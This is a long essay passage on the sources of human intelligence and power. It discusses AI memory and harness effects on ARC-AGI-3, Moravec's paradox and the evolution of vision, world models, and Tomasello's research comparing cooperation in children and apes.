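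These scores describe models that OpenAI has since replaced, and they depend on what counts as memory. A chatbot with saved notes may well recall yesterday's story. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and document searches as workarounds that hide a kind of amnesia, because they require a lot of computation and become unreliable when a task builds up weeks of experience. That is a reasonable complaint about performance, but people also rely on diaries and filing cabinets, so a memory shouldn't be dismissed just because it is stored outside the model.

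Critics also question the scoring. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Under equal weights, the lack of long-term storage lowers its score by only 10 points out of 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports geometric means alongside ordinary averages. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one score near zero pulls the result close to zero. For GPT-5's memory retrieval, the ordinary average is 33.5 out of 100 and the geometric mean is 0.1. The choice between the two measures depends on whether other abilities can make up for missing memory. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests but needed care for the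 rest of his life.

### Learning after training

The obvious remedy is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience after training and retains what it learns. The main difficulty is that new learning tends to overwrite old learning. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small neural network. They taught it to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it lost the first set of sums as it learned the second.

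Modern language models have the same problem. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts, then tested it on general questions it could answer before. When they adjusted all the weights, its score on the general questions fell by 89%. When they used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the score fell by 71%. They also tried a model with a large bank of memory slots, changing only the slots most specific to the new facts. It learned the new facts about as well as with the other methods, and its score on the general questions fell by 11%.

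Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested LoRA as one possible form of long-term memory. Lin and colleagues' result suggests that LoRA would need considerable changes first, while their own method suggests that researchers can reduce forgetting through engineering. But learning a batch of facts in an experiment is much easier than learning from months of work, where a system also has to decide what is worth keeping and what was a mistake.

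### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

A test in September 2026 came close to a removal test on a machine. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Scores depend on how few actions a player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports results for OpenAI's newest model in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines, among other things, which tools it can use and what it can carry over from one step to the next.

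In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It also kept Astra's private reasoning from earlier moves and used compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier work. The best scores were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one with OpenAI's features. These scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, so the rows below make a fairer comparison.

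| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better context management raised Astra's score at every setting. Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with it than at the highest setting without it. It also used about half as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, on games it solved in both harnesses.

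OpenAI had already seen a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the test's original harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The original harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with it.

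The weights and the games were the same in both of ARC Prize's harnesses, so the gap must come from the harness. The two harness descriptions are mostly about what the model can carry forward, which makes memory the most likely explanation. But the published scores combine the effects of retained reasoning and compaction, and neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives separate figures for the two. According to OpenAI, retained reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol think less before each action and learn better over time, and compaction then raised its score with fewer tokens. Compaction may help partly because models work slightly worse when their context window is nearly full. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so Astra may have done worse in the standard harness because it was working in an unfamiliar way as well as because it had less information. Astra could keep notes in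 the standard harness too, so ARC Prize compared two kinds of memory, not memory with none.

Memory does not explain everything either. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Using the newer model raised the score by about 55 points in that harness, and switching to the other harness added 36 more at the same reasoning effort. The second gain might have been larger if the scale had not ended at 100%.

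A researcher could isolate the effect of memory by testing retained reasoning and compaction separately, and by replacing the retained reasoning with the same amount of irrelevant text to see whether its content matters. Testing models trained without access to their earlier reasoning would show how much unfamiliarity with working that way contributes. None of these experiments would test continual learning, because Astra's weights did not change during the games. Nothing it worked out would help it in a later conversation unless someone supplied the notes.

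## Perception and action, from the 1980s to 2026

The games in ARC-AGI-3 use grids of coloured squares, so players never have to recognise a cup in poor light or pick it up without breaking it. In the 1980s several roboticists concluded that these everyday skills were the harder part of intelligence, and that people overlooked them because nearly everyone has them. If they were right, reasoning may be a small, recent addition to the human mind and an unlikely source of human power.

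### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

According to *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), researchers at MIT and Stanford discovered that perception and action were harder to automate than reasoning when they connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the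 moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

Moravec also compared the circuits of the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work, and roughly estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match one retina. He scaled this up to ten trillion for a whole brain. He judged that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

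His explanation was evolutionary. The ancestors of humans survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving well, and natural selection organised large parts of their brains for these tasks. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it, and people seemed good at it only because they had no competition.

Moravec's forecasts were less accurate. He expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought some would clean bathrooms and cook. A gaming graphics card from 2022 can do about 80 trillion calculations per second, eight times his estimate for the brain, but nobody can make a good household robot just by putting one in a machine. Either his estimate was too low or computing speed was not the main obstacle.

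### Brooks's timeline

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks used dates to make the evolutionary argument in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). The table gives most of those dates and the share of life's 3.5-billion-year history that came after each one.

| Event | Brooks's date (years ago) | Share of life's history remaining |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.5 billion | 100% |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion | 71% |
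| First fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 16% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 7% |
| Primates | 120 million | 3% |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 0.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 0.07% |
| Farming | 19,000 | 0.0005% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 0.0001% |

If the history of life lasted one day, humans would appear about a minute before midnight and start farming in the last half-second. Brooks inferred from this timeline that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. He therefore built insect-like robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, with no central model of the world.

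Some of Brooks's dates, including the one for farming, are now outdated, but correcting them would change little. A bigger problem is that 84% of his timeline had passed before the first vertebrate, and for most of that time life consisted of single cells, which had no eyes or limbs. Seeing and moving in the sense that interested him took about 550 million years to evolve, which is still 220 times as long as humans have existed by his dates.

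The time a skill took to appear is also a poor measure of how hard it was to evolve, because selection may not have favoured it for most of that time. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger (1994) calculated how long a flat patch of light-sensitive cells would take to become an eye with a lens if every small change had to improve the image. Using deliberately cautious assumptions, they estimated that it would take fewer than 364,000 generations. At one generation a year, that is about 1/1,500 of the 550 million years. They modelled the eye but not the brain that interprets the image.

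Ranking skills by how often they evolved reverses Brooks's ranking. Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated in 1977 that eyes had evolved independently at least 40 times. Minds capable of science have evolved once, which suggests that reasoning is harder than seeing. But a single case is weak evidence, and the first species to build cities may well prevent another from doing so.

Perception doesn't necessarily give its owner more power than reasoning does, even if it is harder to evolve or build. The liver is hundreds of millions of years old and no engineer can build one, but it doesn't give humans power over pigs, which have livers too. Moravec said that most animals share the human skill at perceiving and moving. His argument helps explain why robots were clumsy, but a skill that most animals share can't by itself explain why one species came to dominate the others.

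### Did eyes start the arms race?

Perception could still matter indirectly, by driving the evolution of other abilities. In his book *In the Blink of an Eye* (2003), the Oxford zoologist Andrew Parker argued that vision set off the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution about 540 million years ago when many of the main animal groups first appear in the fossil record.

*On the origins of arrestin and rhodopsin* sets out his reasoning. Earlier animals had soft bodies. Once some could see, they could hunt by sight, and those with rigid limbs and jaws caught more. Prey with shells, spines or camouflage then did better. Each change in predators or prey favoured a further change in the other, much as in Pinker's account of plants and the animals that eat them.

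Parker relied heavily on trilobites, extinct sea animals with compound eyes like those of insects. The review of his book in American Scientist (2003) objected that trilobites appeared many millions of years after the explosion began, when it was, if anything, dying down. It also objected that eyes must have evolved gradually from spots that could tell only light from dark, so there was no single moment when animals began to see. Nilsson and Pelger's calculation weakens the second objection, because a gradual change over half a million years would look sudden in the fossil record. The first objection is more damaging, although other animals may have had good eyes before trilobites did.

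Genetic evidence gives Parker some support. *Phylostratigraphic profiles reveal a deep evolutionary history* reports that, among vertebrate sense organs, those for vision were the first to reach roughly their present complexity. Some researchers had argued that smell came first. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* found that nervous system traits changed fastest shortly before the Cambrian, and movement traits somewhat later, around its start. But the paper concludes that this timing mostly doesn't help to choose between the competing explanations.

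Vision was probably one of several causes. It helped to produce flies and octopuses as well as people, and it began doing so more than 500 million years before people started farming.

### The view from the waterline

A second account concerns the vertebrates that moved from water onto land. In *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* (2017), the neuroscientist and engineer Malcolm MacIver, the palaeontologist Lars Schmitz and colleagues argued that these animals' eyes changed before their limbs did. They studied 59 fossils from before, during and after the move. According to Northwestern University's *Vision, Not Limbs, Led Fish Onto Land 385 Million Years Ago* (2017), the average eye socket grew from 13 to 36 millimetres over 12 million years. The eyes also shifted from the sides of the head to the top.

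MacIver and colleagues think the animals hunted like crocodiles, with their eyes just above the water. Millipedes, spiders and other invertebrates had been living on land for about 50 million years and had never met a vertebrate predator there. An animal that could see this food and struggle a short way towards it would have eaten better, and selection could then have turned fins into legs.

The argument depends on how differently light travels in water and air. In *The neuroecology of the water-to-land transition*, MacIver and Finlay give the distances at which eyes of different sizes could see a black disc 30 centimetres across in bright daylight.

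| Eye diameter | Coastal or fresh water | Very clear water | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 7.2 m | 49.0 m | 480 m |
| 20 mm | 7.5 m | 52.4 m | 801 m |
| 30 mm | 7.7 m | 54.6 m | 1,076 m |

Tripling the size of the eye lets an animal see half a metre farther in ordinary water and almost 600 metres farther in air. Eyes use a lot of energy, so large ones would have been wasteful for an animal that looked only through water. The fossil record is consistent with this. In a group that later returned to living entirely in water, the average eye socket shrank to 14 millimetres, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Did Life Move to Land?* (2017).

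There is therefore good evidence that these animals looked through air, but weaker evidence that what they saw drew them onto land, because limbs could have evolved for another reason, such as pushing through weeds in shallow water. MacIver and Finlay accept that it is less clear what the animals used their longer sight for.

A longer view also takes in far more space. An animal that can look in every direction surveys a volume of

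*V* = (4/3)π*r*³,

where *r* is how far it can see. If *r* grows a hundredfold, *V* grows a millionfold, and this is the figure MacIver usually gives. It depends heavily on where the animal started. Going from small eyes in coastal water to large eyes in air multiplies the range by 149 and the volume by 3.3 million. Starting from very clear water, the range grows 22-fold and the volume only about 10,600-fold. Food on land also lies mostly along the ground, so area may be a better measure than volume. Area grows with *r*², which turns a hundredfold longer view into 10,000 times as much ground. Any of these would have been an enormous change for the animal.

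### When it pays to think ahead

MacIver claims more broadly that seeing further made planning worthwhile. If a predator approaches at 5 metres per second, an animal that first sees it 7.2 metres away has 1.4 seconds to respond and needs a fast reflex. An animal that first sees it 480 metres away has 96 seconds, long enough to compare several escape routes.

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) tested this by simulating prey that had to reach safety on a grid while a predator chased it. In one version, the prey followed a habit, repeating a path that had worked before. In the other, it planned by imagining up to 5,000 situations that could follow from its moves and the predator's responses, and it made a new plan after every step. It could look about six moves ahead, but reaching safety took at least 14.

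In open surroundings like mid-water, seeing further helped the prey survive and made extra planning more useful. But even with a long view, habit did about as well as the most extensive planning, because the same few routes along the edge usually worked. Planning was clearly better only in patchy terrain resembling savanna, where a moderate number of obstacles let the prey move out of sight and change direction. In very dense clutter, the prey had too few options for planning to matter.

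In the simulation, seeing far was not enough to give planners an advantage. They also needed patchy ground to hide in. Two design choices probably exaggerate the advantage of planning. The habitual prey followed its chosen path to the end even if the predator was standing in the way, which few real animals would do. The planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour, which no real animal has.

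Barbara Finlay, an evolutionary neuroscientist who later wrote the 'neuroecology' paper with MacIver, told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that she doubted planning arose only with vision. She pointed to salmon, which find their way upstream by smell. Frogs are also hard to explain, because their ancestors moved onto the same land and could see through the same clear air, yet frogs still catch flies largely by reflex. MacIver may have found one of the conditions under which foresight became useful, but something else must explain why some land animals developed it much further than others.

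### Human senses and human hands

Human eyesight is good but not unusual for an ape. *Representational specializations of the hippocampus in phylogenetic perspective* traces the primate fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives sharp central vision, to early primates that had switched from foraging at night to foraging by day. Monkeys, apes and humans all inherited it. Humans also share three-colour vision with the other apes. Eagles see about twice as much detail as humans, and dogs have a far better sense of smell. Perception therefore fails the difference test, except perhaps for joint attention, in which two people look at the same thing and both know they are doing so.

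Action has a better claim than perception to defining the human era. Neil Roach and colleagues (2013) reported that adult male chimpanzees, though very strong, throw at only about 9 metres per second, a third of the speed a 12-year-old baseball pitcher can reach. Humans throw faster by stretching the tendons and ligaments of the shoulder, like a catapult. The researchers found that the necessary features of the waist, shoulder and arm first appeared together about two million years ago. Throwing lets a hunter injure an animal from a safe distance, so it may well have helped early humans compete with lions and hyenas. But humans could throw well for nearly two million years before anyone farmed.

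The removal test gives different results when one person loses a capacity than when everyone does. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics. He relied on touch, hearing and sighted people who read to him. If everyone went blind, transport would stop and most harvests would fail. Human power depends on sight in that sense, but so does the survival of a troop of baboons.

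### Microscopes and telescopes

One reply is that instruments have extended human perception. People use microscopes, telescopes and radio receivers to detect things that no animal can, and many of these instruments appeared shortly before or during the fastest growth in human power. The telescope dates from 1608, about 150 years before the first factories.

The cube law applies to telescopes too. A lens ten times as wide as the pupil gathers 100 times as much light. Because a star's apparent brightness falls with the square of its distance, an astronomer using that lens can see a given kind of star ten times as far away and survey a thousand times the volume of space. Astronomers could get this gain by buying a larger lens, whereas early vertebrates took 12 million years to evolve larger eyes.

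But seeing more didn't immediately give people more power. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch cloth merchant, saw bacteria through his lenses in 1676. In 1876, Robert Koch showed that one kind causes anthrax. For the 200 years in between, physicians could have looked at bacteria but had little idea what they did. Besides better microscopes, Koch needed methods for growing bacteria outside the body and a theory of disease that others had helped to develop.

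Leeuwenhoek's eyes were probably no better than a forager's. In the formula *P* = *A* × *K*, his lenses and the craft of making glass both belong to *K*, the stock of shared knowledge. The reply shows that perception grew along with human power, but most of that growth came from accumulated culture.

### Machines that see and machines that read

Computers later became much better at perception. In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, a collection that grew to about 14 million labelled photographs. Researchers used part of it for a yearly image-recognition contest. By 2015 the best system's error rate was below 4%, compared with about 5% for one researcher who had trained himself on the task. Machines could name objects in photographs years before they could write a decent essay, although Moravec's paradox would suggest the opposite order.

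Naming a cup is much easier than knowing where it is and what will happen if someone pushes it. In a 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*, Li called the harder ability spatial intelligence and argued that AI needs it next. She wrote that the leading models rarely did better than chance at judging distance, orientation and size, or at mentally rotating objects. She proposed building world models, systems that can generate a consistent three-dimensional scene and predict how it will change when someone acts in it. She had begun a 2024 talk on the subject with the Cambrian explosion and the arrival of sight. Li has a commercial interest in the argument because she runs World Labs, which sells such models.

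Yann LeCun, who was for many years chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued for world models since at least 2022. In simplified form, such a model predicts the next state of the world from the present state *s* and an action *a*:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A robot can run this model forward for several possible actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal, as Mugan and MacIver's prey did. LeCun designs his systems to predict a compressed description that leaves out details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Nobody can predict those details, and a robot crossing the street doesn't need them.

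LeCun supports his case with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes per second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is about as much as the text used to train a large language model. Reading that much text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years. But the two kinds of byte are hardly equivalent, since one moment of vision is nearly the same as the last. LeCun replies that a system learns to predict precisely because of such regularities. Children who are born blind are harder for him to explain. They receive none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason.

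His approach has had modest success with robots. In 2025 Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In unfamiliar places, a robot using the model picked up new objects and put them where they belonged in 65% to 80% of attempts, a lower success rate than that of small children.

Driving is the clearest success so far. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), all at the self-driving company Waymo, estimated that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The cars have laser scanners and radar, which people lack, and drive only in areas the company has mapped. Waymo's engineers started work in 2009, as part of Google, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Moravec's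 paradox may now be more about how much data and engineering a machine needs to acquire a skill than about whether it can acquire it.

Language models were still improving unevenly in 2025. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, mathematics rose from 4 points for GPT-4 to the full 10 for GPT-5, while vision rose from 0 to 4. Newer models have narrowed the gap on at least some visual tasks, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played on grids. But each square has one definite colour, so the games test reasoning about shapes and movement more than sight.

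In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, doubts that high scores of this kind are enough and lists 23 things that any general intelligence would need. One is symbol grounding, the connection of a system's words to something besides other words. Human concepts develop from handling the things they refer to, which a language model has never done. But this account is based on people, the only example available. Bakshi recognises the problem and keeps only those requirements without which a system would fail in some substantial range of tasks.

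Mathematics does not seem to be in that range, because systems trained largely on text now solve research problems in it. Most of them have also trained on images, but images probably do not help much with algebra. A machine can therefore reason very well about at least some subjects with little perception of its own.

Intelligence that lacks a sense may still depend on other people's perception. Saunderson, who was blind, could teach optics because sighted people had described how light behaves, and a language model can predict that a wet glass will slip because many people have watched one slip and written about it. Relying on such descriptions works less well for things people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip the glass, and does not work at all for things nobody has yet observed. To find out whether a new alloy will crack in the cold, someone has to cool a piece of it and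 look.

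## Cooperation and shared goals, from the 1990s to 2026

Joint attention may be the only part of human perception that other apes lack. Michael Tomasello, who has compared apes with young children since the 1990s, thinks it is an early form of the ability that sets humans apart. In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the crucial difference between human thinking and that of other species is the ability to take part in joint activities with shared goals and intentions. Darwin and Pinker had both listed cooperation among the causes of human success. Tomasello makes the stronger claim that language, institutions and much of what people call intelligence grew out of it.

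### From a glance to a rule

Shared intentionality develops in steps. The first is following another's gaze, which involves no sharing. When a mother glances at a dog, her baby can find it by looking where she looks. Chimpanzees also follow gazes, and will move to see what a person is looking at when a barrier hides it from them.

In joint attention, the baby also looks back at the mother to check that she has seen the dog, and may point at it without wanting anything. Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues (2004) found that one-year-olds pointed more often when an adult looked back and forth between them and the object, and talked about it, than when the adult looked only at the child or only at the object. In *The Gap is Social*, Tomasello and Moll (2010) say these skills begin at around one year.

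People with a joint goal also take on roles. When a toddler holds a bag open while his father drops toys into it, they do different jobs to reach a goal they both want. Each understands the other's job well enough to swap, and each expects the other to finish.

Group norms extend such expectations to everyone. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues (2008) taught young children a made-up game and then had a puppet play it differently. Three-year-olds protested, even though the puppet's mistake did them no harm.

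In *A Natural History of Human Thinking* (2014), Tomasello proposed that human ancestors went through similar stages. Perhaps 400,000 years ago, they came to depend on finding food in small parties and preferred partners who did their share. Much later, modern humans extended this cooperation to whole groups, whose members followed the same norms even with people they had never met. The dates are educated guesses because there is no direct fossil evidence of joint goals.

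Tomasello often uses the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, to show what these early parties had to solve. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes everyone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth four hares, and each of the other hunters turns up with probability *q*. In a party of *n*, going for the stag pays if

4*q*^(*n*−1) > 1.

*q* has to exceed 25% for two hunters and 97% for fifty. A look and a nod may be enough for a pair, but a party of fifty needs something that makes nearly everyone reliable, such as a norm with a penalty for breaking it. The threshold is lower in real hunts, because a large party can usually spare a few people.

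### One set of tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this kind of theory against the simpler idea that humans have greater general intelligence. If that idea is right, better memory, faster learning and sounder inference should help with every sort of problem, so children should beat apes by as much on tasks about objects as on tasks about people.

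Herrmann and colleagues, including Tomasello, instead thought evolution had mainly given young children skills for communicating and learning from others, which children later use to absorb everything else their society knows. They therefore expected children to be ahead only on social tasks before school has had much effect.

They tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, aged 3 to 21, at sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. They also tested 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year. Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The table gives the share of correct responses.

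| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Remember where a reward is | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| Track a reward after a hidden move | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Track it through a rotation | 55% | 56% | 46% |
| Track it as locations change | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Pick the larger amount | 71% | 66% | 64% |
| Pick it after something is added | 64% | 69% | 61% |
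| Find a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Find it by how it changes an object's appearance | 83% | 68% | 64% |
| Get a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tell useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copy a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Use a person's cue to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesture to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
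| Suit a gesture to the other's attention | 59% | 34% | 26% |
| Follow a gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Infer what someone tried to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The overall scores match the cultural prediction closely, but the separate tasks match it less well. The tie on physical tasks depends partly on the stick task, which had only one trial. Without it, and with the other tasks weighted as before, the children average 73% and the chimpanzees 67%. The children's lead on social tasks depends heavily on copying a demonstrated solution, which had three trials. Without that task, the lead shrinks from 38 points to 20.

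Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did better on three of the four tasks about causes, and they offered a second explanation. Humans may be especially good at thinking about causes they can't see, such as other people's thoughts. If so, the human advantage would not be purely social. It might have evolved for understanding people and spread to objects later.

### Testers, cages and upbringing

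The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner, with Andrew Whiten (2008), objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that a human tester puts apes at a disadvantage mainly in the social tasks, because the tester is part of the task. The children dealt with their own species, sat with a parent and heard instructions, while the apes were confined and alone with a human. In other experiments, apes had learned readily from a familiar ape.

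In a reply printed with the letter, Herrmann and colleagues said that, where possible, they had chosen social tasks on which earlier studies found no substantial difference between human and ape partners. They had also measured how participants reacted to strange people and objects, and the children were shyer than the apes. But they narrowed their claim about copying. They accepted that apes are skilled at learning from others, and said they had found only that children more often follow the exact method they are shown, while apes often prefer their own. A chimpanzee score of 10% on that task therefore doesn't mean that chimpanzees learn little by watching.

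The dispute was partly between colleagues. According to *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, Boesch and Tomasello co-directed an institute in Leipzig in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Boesch complained of a double standard, in which researchers assumed that people learn their customs from one another but demanded proof of how apes learn theirs.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, objected more broadly to nine studies that claimed a human advantage, including Herrmann's. In all nine, the apes were in cages and the children were not, and the two groups had very different upbringings. Unlike most captive apes, a German two-year-old has grown up among people who point at things. In one of the studies, children did better than the apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but two apes that had been raised in human homes or similar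 surroundings did about as well as the children.

Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern with tasks like Herrmann's. A small group of apes raised in constant communication with people did better than apes raised in ordinary captivity, especially at communicating, and scored much like the children in Herrmann's study. Tomasello and Call (2008) also cite evidence that human-raised apes have more cognitive skills to argue that captivity doesn't make apes look less capable than they are. The same evidence suggests that upbringing explains part of the children's lead. It can't explain all of the difference that exists by adulthood, because no human-raised ape has come close to an adult human's command of language.

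Early hardship is a less likely explanation for the apes' low social scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compared young orphaned apes with mother-raised apes of similar age. The orphans did as well as the others on social tasks but worse on physical ones, though each group had at most 14 animals.

Herrmann's apes were also older than her children. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (2014) removed that difference by comparing 48 children with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged two to four. At two, children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children had moved ahead, while the apes still performed like two-year-olds. The cultural account predicts this, because children need time to absorb what others know. But children who were better learners in general would also need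 time to pull ahead, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Researchers have since given all or part of Herrmann's battery to ten other primate species, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes, whose brains are much larger. The title of *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar claim about a bird. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a test in which 37 parrots often did no better than guessing, yet had social scores similar to those of chimpanzees. Monkeys may be as clever as apes. If they are not, the battery misses real differences, and a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weak evidence that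 the two are equally able.

Later analyses have also questioned whether ape abilities divide into physical and social. Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019), in *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence*, reanalysed several sets of scores, including those of Herrmann's chimpanzees and children, and found that separate abilities explained them better than a single general one. Herrmann and Call, in *Are there geniuses among the apes?*, found no general factor either, contrary to the primate studies that report one. In 2026, *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* followed 48 apes through six tasks over a year and a half. Lasting differences between individuals best predicted their scores. Manuel Bohn, one of the researchers, said in Discover Wildlife's *Researchers tested the cognitive ability of apes* that the apes' abilities did not form the clusters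 a human would expect.

These analyses concern how abilities vary within a species, so they don't explain why one species outperforms another. But they make it less certain that an ape's average score on "physical" tasks measures a single ability.

### Pulling together

Herrmann's battery tested individuals one at a time, but other experiments showed that apes can work as partners. Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Tomasello (2006) put food on a board that chimpanzees could move only by pulling both ends of a rope at once. When the task was too hard for one chimpanzee, it unlocked a door to let a partner in, and the chimpanzees learned to choose the more effective of two partners. Malini Suchak and colleagues (2016) let 11 chimpanzees choose their partners freely and counted more than 3,500 acts of cooperation in 94 one-hour sessions, far more than acts of competition.

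Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello (2006) looked for commitment to a joint goal. An adult played and solved problems with 32 toddlers and three young chimpanzees, then stopped without warning. The toddlers tried to get the adult to start again, even in games that produced no reward, but the chimpanzees never tried. However, three chimpanzees are too few to represent a species, and their partner was human. When Raphaela Heesen and colleagues (2021) watched apes play with and groom one another, bonobos exchanged looks or signals before 90% of these interactions and chimpanzees before 69%. Most of the apes also signalled before leaving, so they may have some sense that it is rude to abandon a joint activity.

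Children and chimpanzees differ more clearly in how they share. Katharina Hamann and colleagues (2011) had pairs of three-year-olds pull together on an apparatus that gave three rewards to one child and one to the other. The child with three handed one over much more often than when the rewards had come without joint work. Working together made no such difference to chimpanzees. Sharing after joint work could matter a great deal for hunting, because partners who get a fair share of the meat have a reason to come back.

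### White eyes and tame foxes

The human eye may have evolved to make cooperation easier. Hiromi Kobayashi and Shiro Kohshima reported in 1997 that people, unlike other primates, have a large, exposed white area around the iris, which makes it easy to see where they are looking. In 2007 Tomasello and colleagues developed this into the cooperative eye hypothesis, which holds that white eyes evolved because they help people follow one another's gaze when working or communicating together. In their study, an experimenter looked at the ceiling by moving only his head, only his eyes, or both. Apes mostly followed his head, while human infants relied more on his eyes. Because showing where one is looking also helps rivals, eyes like this would be an advantage only among fairly friendly companions.

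The hypothesis has lost some support. Juan Olvido Perea-García and colleagues (2019) pointed out that chimpanzees and bonobos also have eyes with strong contrast. In bonobos, as in humans, the area around the iris is lighter than the iris itself, while in chimpanzees it is darker. Kai Caspar and colleagues (2021) compared humans, great apes and gibbons, and found that eye colouring fitted poorly with how each species uses gaze. In the hypothesis's favour, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2022) found that when pictures were small or dark, both people and chimpanzees could judge gaze direction more easily from human eyes than from chimpanzee eyes. White eyes probably help others follow a person's gaze, but they may have evolved for some other reason.

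Herrmann's co-author Hare and the primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed a broader explanation for human friendliness. According to their self-domestication hypothesis, natural selection made humans less aggressive, much as breeders did with dogs, and this improved their social skills.

They drew on an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959. He bred only the tamest farm foxes in each generation. Their descendants sought human company, and some also had floppy ears or white patches. In 2005 Hare and colleagues reported that young foxes from this line followed human pointing as well as puppies did and better than ordinary foxes, although nobody had bred them for this skill. Herrmann and colleagues note a similar pattern in dogs, which do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones.

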